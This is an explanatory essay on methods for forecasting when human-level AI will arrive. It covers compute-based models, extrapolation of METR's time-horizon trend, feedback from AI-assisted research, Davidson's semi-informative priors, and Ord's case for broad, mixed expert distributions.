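Cotra's list of inputs did not cover some developments after 2020. She left out the length of training runs, which seemed a harmless simplification, but companies have since made their runs longer. Since 2024 they have also let models use more computing power before answering, which improves the answers without further training. Alexander doubts that this matters much on a scale of many orders of magnitude, but a forecast that counts only training compute would miss the gain entirely, however accurate its training figures.

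Cotra's forecast also omitted factors that could delay the date. It estimated how much companies would be willing to spend, but not whether they might own enough hardware and decide not to use it. OpenAI, for example, already had the computers when it paused some of its training in August 2026.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she had entered the rates of progress as fixed numbers. Giving each rate a range would have helped, and might have shown how much the forecast depended on the algorithms she had studied least. But it would not have accounted for any variables she had not thought of.

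Cotra allowed for the possibility that all her anchors were wrong by assigning 10% to "none of these". But she treated that entire 10% as no transformative AI this century, so it covered only surprises that cause delay. A variable missing from the model can just as easily bring the date forward, as longer training runs did. A forecaster could widen Cotra's distribution in both directions to allow for this, but the model doesn't determine by how much.

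## Forecasting by extending a measured trend

A forecaster can choose a measure of how capable AI systems are, plot it against time and extend the line. Unlike Cotra's approach, this doesn't require listing the causes of progress, so a new method would affect the line whether or not anyone had foreseen it. In 2013 MIRI wrote that such a forecast needs a measure that grows predictably enough to extend, and a level of that measure that reliably means human-level AI has arrived. Computer chess had both, since progress was steady and the level to reach was the world champion's strength. Kurzweil extended the chess trend and came close to the right year. MIRI knew of no such measure for AI as a whole.

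### Why extending a line can work

Many technologies besides computer chips have improved at a fairly steady rate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws of how costs fall, using data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, it fitted each law to the data up to a past date and checked the resulting forecasts against later costs. The most accurate forecasts came from Wright's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. A more complicated law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly.

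The two simple laws give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one is badly wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction. But their forecasts would differ if production stopped growing. Someone who extends an AI trend by date, as in a Moore's law forecast, assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep growing as before.

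Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, its trend, plus a random shock whose effect never wears off. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, her expected squared error is

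(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the unit is the square of a typical yearly shock. The τ in the bracket comes from the new shock that each year adds. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which takes the forecast further off course every year. More data reduce this second part but not the first. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well, and it is close to 1 unless m is small.

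If the forecaster looks ten years ahead using five yearly changes, the formula gives 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so a typical error is √60, or 7.7 times the typical yearly shock. With 16 yearly changes it is 4.3 times, and even with unlimited data it would be 3.2 times. For solar panels, whose typical yearly price shock is about 15%, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 3.2, 1.9 or 1.6, respectively.

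Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After allowing for this, they gave solar panels a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 the price had fallen from 82 cents a watt to roughly 10 cents, which was faster than their central forecast but within the range they considered likely.

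The test makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting halfway through the period wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. The results also concern only the first of MIRI's two requirements. They help predict the price of a transistor in 2035, but not how many transistors a thinking machine needs.

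### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Trends in most AI test scores are hard to extend into the future. Scores can't go above 100%, and once models get close to that, researchers write a harder test with a new scale. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has yet written tests that would challenge them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a common scale by measuring the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people.

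*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

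To summarise a model's results, METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. The values of h and β are those that best fit the model's successes and failures. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore succeed on about 80% of 24-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of ten-hour tasks.

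A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

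GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If their one-hour tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which moves the line up without making it steeper. By extending the line, they expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

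### Two slopes and several finishing lines

Progress has since been faster than that trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. By these estimates, horizons doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019, but every 89 days for models released since 2024. The 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because METR later corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models.

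Recent models are a better guide to current conditions, but two years of data give only a rough slope. The faster pace also may not last. Companies have been using more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable part of the computing budget. After that, the computing power used for it can't keep growing much faster than the total budget.

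By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to one working month (167 hours) requires log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. The table includes two higher levels that a forecaster might choose.

| Horizon chosen as human level | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days per doubling | Wait at 196 days per doubling |
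|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 300 days | 665 days |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 620 days | 1,370 days |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 1,090 days | 2,410 days |

Extending the trend from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, gives dates from January 2027 to December 2029 for AI to complete tasks that take a month or a year. Choosing the slower slope makes the wait 2.2 times as long, and choosing a year instead of a month makes it 2.1 times as long. The choice of threshold therefore matters about as much as the slope, but forecasters have data to argue from only for the slope.

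*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, used a set of tasks that included much longer ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

This allows a rough check of both slopes. OpenAI released Astra about 170 days after METR tested Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 hours, the faster slope gives a horizon of about 60 hours at Astra's release, and the slower one gives about 29. A 40-hour week falls between them. The check is weak because METR had changed the tasks and because 16 hours was a lower bound. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it will reach a working month around April 2027 and a working year around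 May 2028.

### What the horizon doesn't measure

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its earlier task set had too few long tasks. Adding long tasks is expensive because, to time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each, and some of them would fail.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take someone who knows the project about one to three hours.

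METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to tasks outside software, including driving and using a computer, though much of the data was less reliable. METR found similar exponential growth but different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for one kind of work is a thousandth as long as that for software, it is about ten doublings behind, or about two and a half years at the faster rate and more than five at the slower one.

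Work that requires judgment is another gap. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research question is worth asking, so judgment is harder to train and test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in the November update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the 2025 study, models also did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both. Judgment may therefore be improving at a similar rate from a lower level, but two tests at a single date can't show that.

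Even a perfectly measured horizon would not settle how long a horizon human-level AI requires. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, lack units of constant size. Going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from one month to two. If a year-long project is mostly a series of week-long ones, a system with a horizon of a few weeks could already do most jobs. But long projects may depend on abilities that short ones hardly use, such as noticing in the fifth month that the original plan was a mistake.

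Sarma and colleagues don't settle this, but they suggest that planners should reconsider the assumptions behind later dates for AGI once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. They treat the horizon as a warning sign, which requires much less evidence than treating it as a definition.

### Nine minutes at Google

AI agents appear to do worse on real work inside AI companies than on the benchmark. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

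A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. Naam thinks closing it will take longer, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Results differ at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Some of the improvement could have come from researchers giving the agents different tasks.

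Both findings can be true because the agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If agents often fail at some kinds of task, however short, the overall 80% horizon will stay short even while they improve quickly on long tasks of other kinds. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that AI can't yet be left alone with most research work, but weaker evidence that progress is slow.

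### A line that bends upwards

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In its models, the project extends the trend but also assumes that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner.

The 2025 model behind *AI 2027* started from METR's horizons and estimated when AI would be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, then added a speed-up from AI's help with research. The argument for the curve was that a system better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite.

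In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main objections was mathematical. If the first doubling takes T days and each later one takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With T at 120 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,200 days, whatever its starting length. A horizon that starts at 16 hours reaches a working year in about 630 days, and one that starts a thousand times shorter, at about a minute, takes only about a year longer. The model's forecast therefore depended very little on how capable AI was at the start, which is strange for a forecast meant to extend a measured trend.

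titotal also argued that the curve had little justification and fitted METR's past data poorly. METR's own comparison supports the second complaint to some extent. For models released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The argument about infinite horizons shows at most that growth must speed up before AI surpasses people at everything. It doesn't show that the speeding up has begun.

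The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism. In December 2025 it added a note that the original forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, and it released a rebuilt model. In the new version, AI first takes over programming, then becomes better at choosing which experiments to run, and finally improves itself with little human help. Limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow this down. The project now forecast that programming would be automated about three years later than in the old model, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime.

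In April 2026, the group put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months and moved its dates earlier. It moved them earlier again in November. Its forecasts have moved by years in both directions since *AI 2027*, and the largest delay came from a changed assumption about feedback. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he disagrees with the group about this.

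### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI's help with research makes AI progress accelerate only if research speeds up faster than the work needed for each improvement grows. Suppose each improvement in AI makes research *a* times as fast, but makes the next improvement *b* times as much work. The next improvement then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the last. If *a* is 1.4 and *b* is 1.26, each step takes 10% less time than the one before, as on the curve titotal criticised. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1.4, each step takes 17% longer than the last, even though AI is helping.

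In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, but said that people still set research priorities. Both announcements suggest that AI was contributing more to research, but neither measured how much faster AI was improving as a result.

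Between August and October, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the effect was substantial. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, so without AI the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one. METR also saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that judgment.

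Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said they mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, some estimated that it made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave this very little weight, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

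The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR was confident that it did not come from faster growth in computing power. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because spending also pays for staff and data. But if the economists are right, the 80% is probably too high.

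If METR's estimate is about right, a is greater than 1 at Anthropic. Whether a is greater than b depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists estimates that rose in about six weeks from at least 1.5, to 1.7, and then to 1.9. But the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, and all three figures lie within the range METR considers possible, 1.3 to 3. A speed-up that kept growing over several generations of models, measured the same way each time, would be better evidence.

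Until then, forecasters can easily count the feedback twice. If AI assistance produced part of the recent acceleration, the 3.6-month doubling time already includes it. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a speed-up for AI research should add only the help that future systems will give beyond what today's systems provide.

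## Representing the uncertainty as one probability distribution

Every method so far gives dates that depend on something nobody has measured, such as the computing power a mind needs or the time horizon that would count as human level. A forecaster who wants a single probability distribution might instead start from the fact that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and, by most definitions, haven't succeeded.

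In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out what someone who knew little about AI should believe about when AGI will arrive. By AGI he means software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and who received a yearly report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI yet.

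### Seventy failed years

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked a similar question: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow, if you know only that it has risen on each of the past n days? His rule of succession in effect adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and takes the proportion of days on which the sun rose. This gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If each year of AI research counts as a trial, seventy years without success give a 1 in 72 chance of success next year.

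The rule gives poor estimates when there is no record of past attempts. It starts by giving success a chance of one half, so the Dartmouth researchers should have been 91% sure of building AGI within ten years, or 99% sure if they had counted months instead of years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and the answer shouldn't depend on the unit of time.

Davidson lets the forecaster choose the first year's chance, 1/N. In the version he prefers, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing in every one of the next m years is then

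(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

P(success within m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table applies the formula to the seventy years since 1956.

| First year's chance | Chance, as of 1956, of success within 70 years | Chance, after 70 failures, of success in the next 10 |
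|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 59% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 6.5% | 0.9% |

First-year chances of 1/2 and 1/300 differ 150-fold, but after seventy failures the chances they imply for the next ten years differ less than fivefold, because the failures greatly reduce the high starting estimate and barely change the low one.

Davidson chose N by looking at comparable efforts. He listed eleven major advances by scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years. Because that list contains only successes, he also made a more cautious estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. His best data showed that mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of settling any given well-known conjecture in a year, though that isn't much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central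 estimate, and he calls all the arguments for it fairly weak.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online explanation of the method, objected that research has no clear "first trial", let alone a sensible probability for one. Davidson doesn't believe research is literally a series of lottery draws, and he also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower odds in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two, because they don't assume many steps remain. This is a good answer to the complaint about lotteries, but 1/300 is still a guess.

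### Counting effort instead of years

AI research uses far more people and computing each year now than it did in the 1960s. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation, counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, and then did the same with each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so he expected unusually many trials in the years after 2020. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing.

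He began with 30% of the weight on each version and 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), his distribution reaches a 10% chance of AGI in about 2044 and a 50% chance after 2100.

The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 depends on when the count of failed years starts. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting in 1956 gives 4.2%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, gives 0.2%. But people made very little technological progress in most of those additional years. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth, the ancient starting date gave 2.7%.

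If a forecaster gives some weight to AGI being impossible, a higher initial estimate of its yearly chance can lead to a lower estimate later, as Davidson described in the discussion below *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Suppose that in 1956 she puts 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule, which gives a first-year chance of 1/2. Failure until 2020 is certain if AGI is impossible but very unlikely under Laplace's rule, so by 2020 "impossible" has more than 90% of the weight, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If she had used a first-year chance of 1/100 instead, the failure would have been less unlikely, so "impossible" would have only 29% of the weight and the chance by 2036 would be 6.3%.

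### How far the floor holds

Davidson left out what AI systems can do, which many people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he warned that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. His figures also shrink as time passes. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2028, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4%, mainly because half of the sixteen years it covers will have passed.

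The method is still useful for setting a lower bound, because it shows that the long record of failure is only weak evidence that AGI is far away. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5% for 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Someone who now gives AGI a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving in the next ten years needs either a belief like that or specific evidence that AGI is far away. Such evidence existed in 2020, when AI systems were weak, but it is harder to find in late 2026, when AI can complete some tasks that take a person a week. The lower bound is therefore better supported now than when Davidson proposed it.

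Getting from the floor to a much higher number takes strong evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how strong:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | AGI within ten years) / P(evidence | no AGI within ten years)

A 12% chance is odds of about 1 to 7. To move from there to even odds, a forecaster must think recent progress is about seven times as likely if AGI is within ten years as if it isn't. If she starts at 2.6%, she must think it is about 37 times as likely. Someone who agrees with Deutsch that present methods lead away from AGI would expect impressive language models either way, and so would put this ratio close to 1. The two sides therefore disagree about the ratio, which the formula takes as an input and can't determine.

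### Why the dates lean late

AGI can't arrive before today, but there is no latest date by which it must arrive, so a probability distribution over arrival dates usually has a long tail on the late side. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also lengthens that tail. If a forecaster expects a ten-year wait but could be wrong by a factor of three either way, her range runs from about three years to thirty, which is seven years below her estimate and twenty above it.

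Ord's forecast of transformative AI has a long tail of late dates. In Forethought, he gives a median of 2038, twelve years after he wrote, and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5. His cumulative probability rises from 10% to 50% in nine years, then takes another 88 years to reach 90%.

When a distribution is this lopsided, its mode, median and mean differ. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The mode, or most likely single year, is the first, because the chance of arrival in the second year is only 10% of the remaining 90%, and the chance keeps falling after that. The median is the seventh year, when the total chance passes 50%. The mean wait is ten years, because the small chance of a very long wait raises the average. A newspaper could accurately report this forecast as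 "most likely next year", "probably within seven years" or "ten years away on average".

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of 2030. Ord breaks it down by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms together. The next term is the most likely, yet anyone who planned only for it would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. Ord adds that if someone summed up this forecast as "4 years", almost everyone would take it to mean "between 3 and 5 years".

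Ord thinks much of the apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely, both are right on his distribution.

### The chance of never

A mean date is the sum of each possible date multiplied by its probability. If there is even a 1% chance that AGI never arrives, that 1% has no date to multiply, so the mean is undefined. Leaving out "never" gives an average for the cases where AGI does arrive, but small probabilities of very late dates can dominate it. Moving a 5% probability from 2100 to 2500 makes this average twenty years later but leaves a median of 2040 unchanged. In Davidson's formula for calendar years, success is eventually certain, but the mean wait is infinite because the chance of still waiting shrinks so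 slowly.

A median is less fragile, but a reader has to know whether it includes "never". In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on its standing panel. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they would, the median year was 2050. One could easily take this to mean an even chance by 2050, but the two answers together imply

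P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or roughly 40%. The experts' overall median comes later, at the date by which the conditional chance reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. The 40% is only approximate because each of the two answers is the middle one of many, and the same people may not have given both.

The panel's superforecasters had a conditional median of 2047, but that doesn't by itself mean they were more confident of early arrival. Someone with the same conditional median who gave AGI only a 60% chance of arriving this century would put 30% on arrival by 2047.

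### From 2027 to 2050

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). By early August his estimate was 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). In April he had listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the problems still to solve.

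The AI Futures Project gives earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

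In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

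Their forecast for 2027, like the panel's 2050, is conditional, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance to a slowdown that would rule it out, her overall probability is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%.

At the other end, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

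| Forecaster | Event | Stated date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

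### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that people who have followed this debate should not pick a winner. Smart, well-informed people have kept disagreeing even as they all took in new evidence. They also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their arguments. If you hold a narrow range of dates, you are assuming that your equals are very unlikely to be right when they disagree with you, when true equals would be right about half the time.

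His other reason is that many of these people are very unsure. When Epoch AI collected the leading estimates in 2023, every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Forecasts of early and late arrival therefore overlap a good deal, even where their medians are far apart.

Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to use a mixture of three 2023 forecasts, in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI could replace people in 99% of current fully remote jobs. In an equal mixture, the probability of each year is the average of the forecasters' probabilities for that year. If one expert is nearly certain of 2030 and another is nearly certain of 2050, the mixture has a peak at each of those years, whereas averaging their dates gives 2040, which both experts think almost impossible.

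A mixture also includes the disagreement between the forecasters as part of the uncertainty:

variance of the mixture = average of the variances + variance of the means

Suppose each of those two experts' forecasts has a standard deviation of 2 years, and so a variance of 4. Their means lie 10 years on either side of 2040, which adds 100 to the variance of the mixture. The mixture then has a variance of 104 and a standard deviation of about 10 years, five times that of either expert's forecast.

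The method works only if the forecasters are predicting the same event. Ord's three forecasters were, but those in the table above are predicting different events. An average of Hassabis's date for AGI and Erdil's date for the automation of remote work would not be a forecast of either event.

### When a hundred forecasters count as two

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy when the forecasters make different mistakes. Those who read the same reports will tend to make the same ones. If any two of n equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

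n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a hundred forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how such a correlation can arise. Lifland said that his median for an AI able to take over AI research had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and his group called the assessment the biggest single reason for its new dates. thezvi describes many others rethinking their timelines in response to it. If METR overestimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, all these forecasts will have moved too far in the same direction, and comparing them with each other will not reveal the error.

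Company leaders also have reasons to name early dates, since they need to attract investors and recruit staff. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. But such motives don't make a forecast wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most other people had expected too little.

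Shared sources and incentives are good reasons to distrust the middle of a mixture of expert forecasts, but not to make the distribution narrower. An error that all the forecasters share doesn't show up in their disagreement, so the real uncertainty is wider than the mixture suggests. Ord's conclusion that the distribution should be broad therefore still holds, though a forecaster who accepts the objection should treat Ord's median of 2038 as one person's judgment rather than the field's.

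Ord's appeal to equals is the weaker part of his case. Someone who finds a specific mistake in an argument has reason to give it less weight, however clever its author is. Much of the current disagreement also depends on whether benchmarks or records of real work better reflect what AI can do, and people can investigate that. In the same month that the AI Futures Project moved its dates to 2027, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between such forecasts and reality was growing every month. Someone who studied both kinds of evidence closely could reasonably end up with a narrower distribution than Ord's.

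Forecasts have moved a lot, which is perhaps a better reason for a broad distribution. Ord notes that the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, went from about fifty years until AGI to about five in the space of five years. Hassabis said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" in the interview where he gave 2028 or 2029. But a forecaster who can tell which way her next revision will go should make it now, since a good distribution already reflects what she expects to learn. Similarly, thezvi thinks people should have made the November revisions months earlier. He also reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to progress accelerating as it did. When forecasts move by years after a single report, the ranges people gave beforehand were probably too narrow, though an event with a 4% chance does sometimes happen.

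## Representing the uncertainty without a single distribution

Even a very broad distribution assigns exact probabilities. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. He could give reasons for choosing that figure over 1 in 8 or 1 in 3, but no measurement would settle the matter. Some economists, philosophers and policy analysts think that in such cases, giving any single distribution implies more knowledge than anyone has.

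In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk and uncertainty. People can calculate the chances in cases of risk, as an insurer can for house fires, but not in cases of uncertainty. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention as examples of uncertainty. He wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about such matters. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

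Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book on planning decades ahead, use the term deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts don't know, or the people involved in a decision can't agree on, at least one of these:

1. which model describes the forces that will shape the future
2. which probabilities to put into the model
3. how good or bad the possible outcomes would be

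Human-level AI meets all three conditions. Cotra expected computing power to determine the date, while Deutsch thinks the date depends on a missing idea. People who accept Cotra's model still disagree about how much weight each anchor deserves. Some people want human-level AI as soon as possible, while others hope nobody ever builds it.

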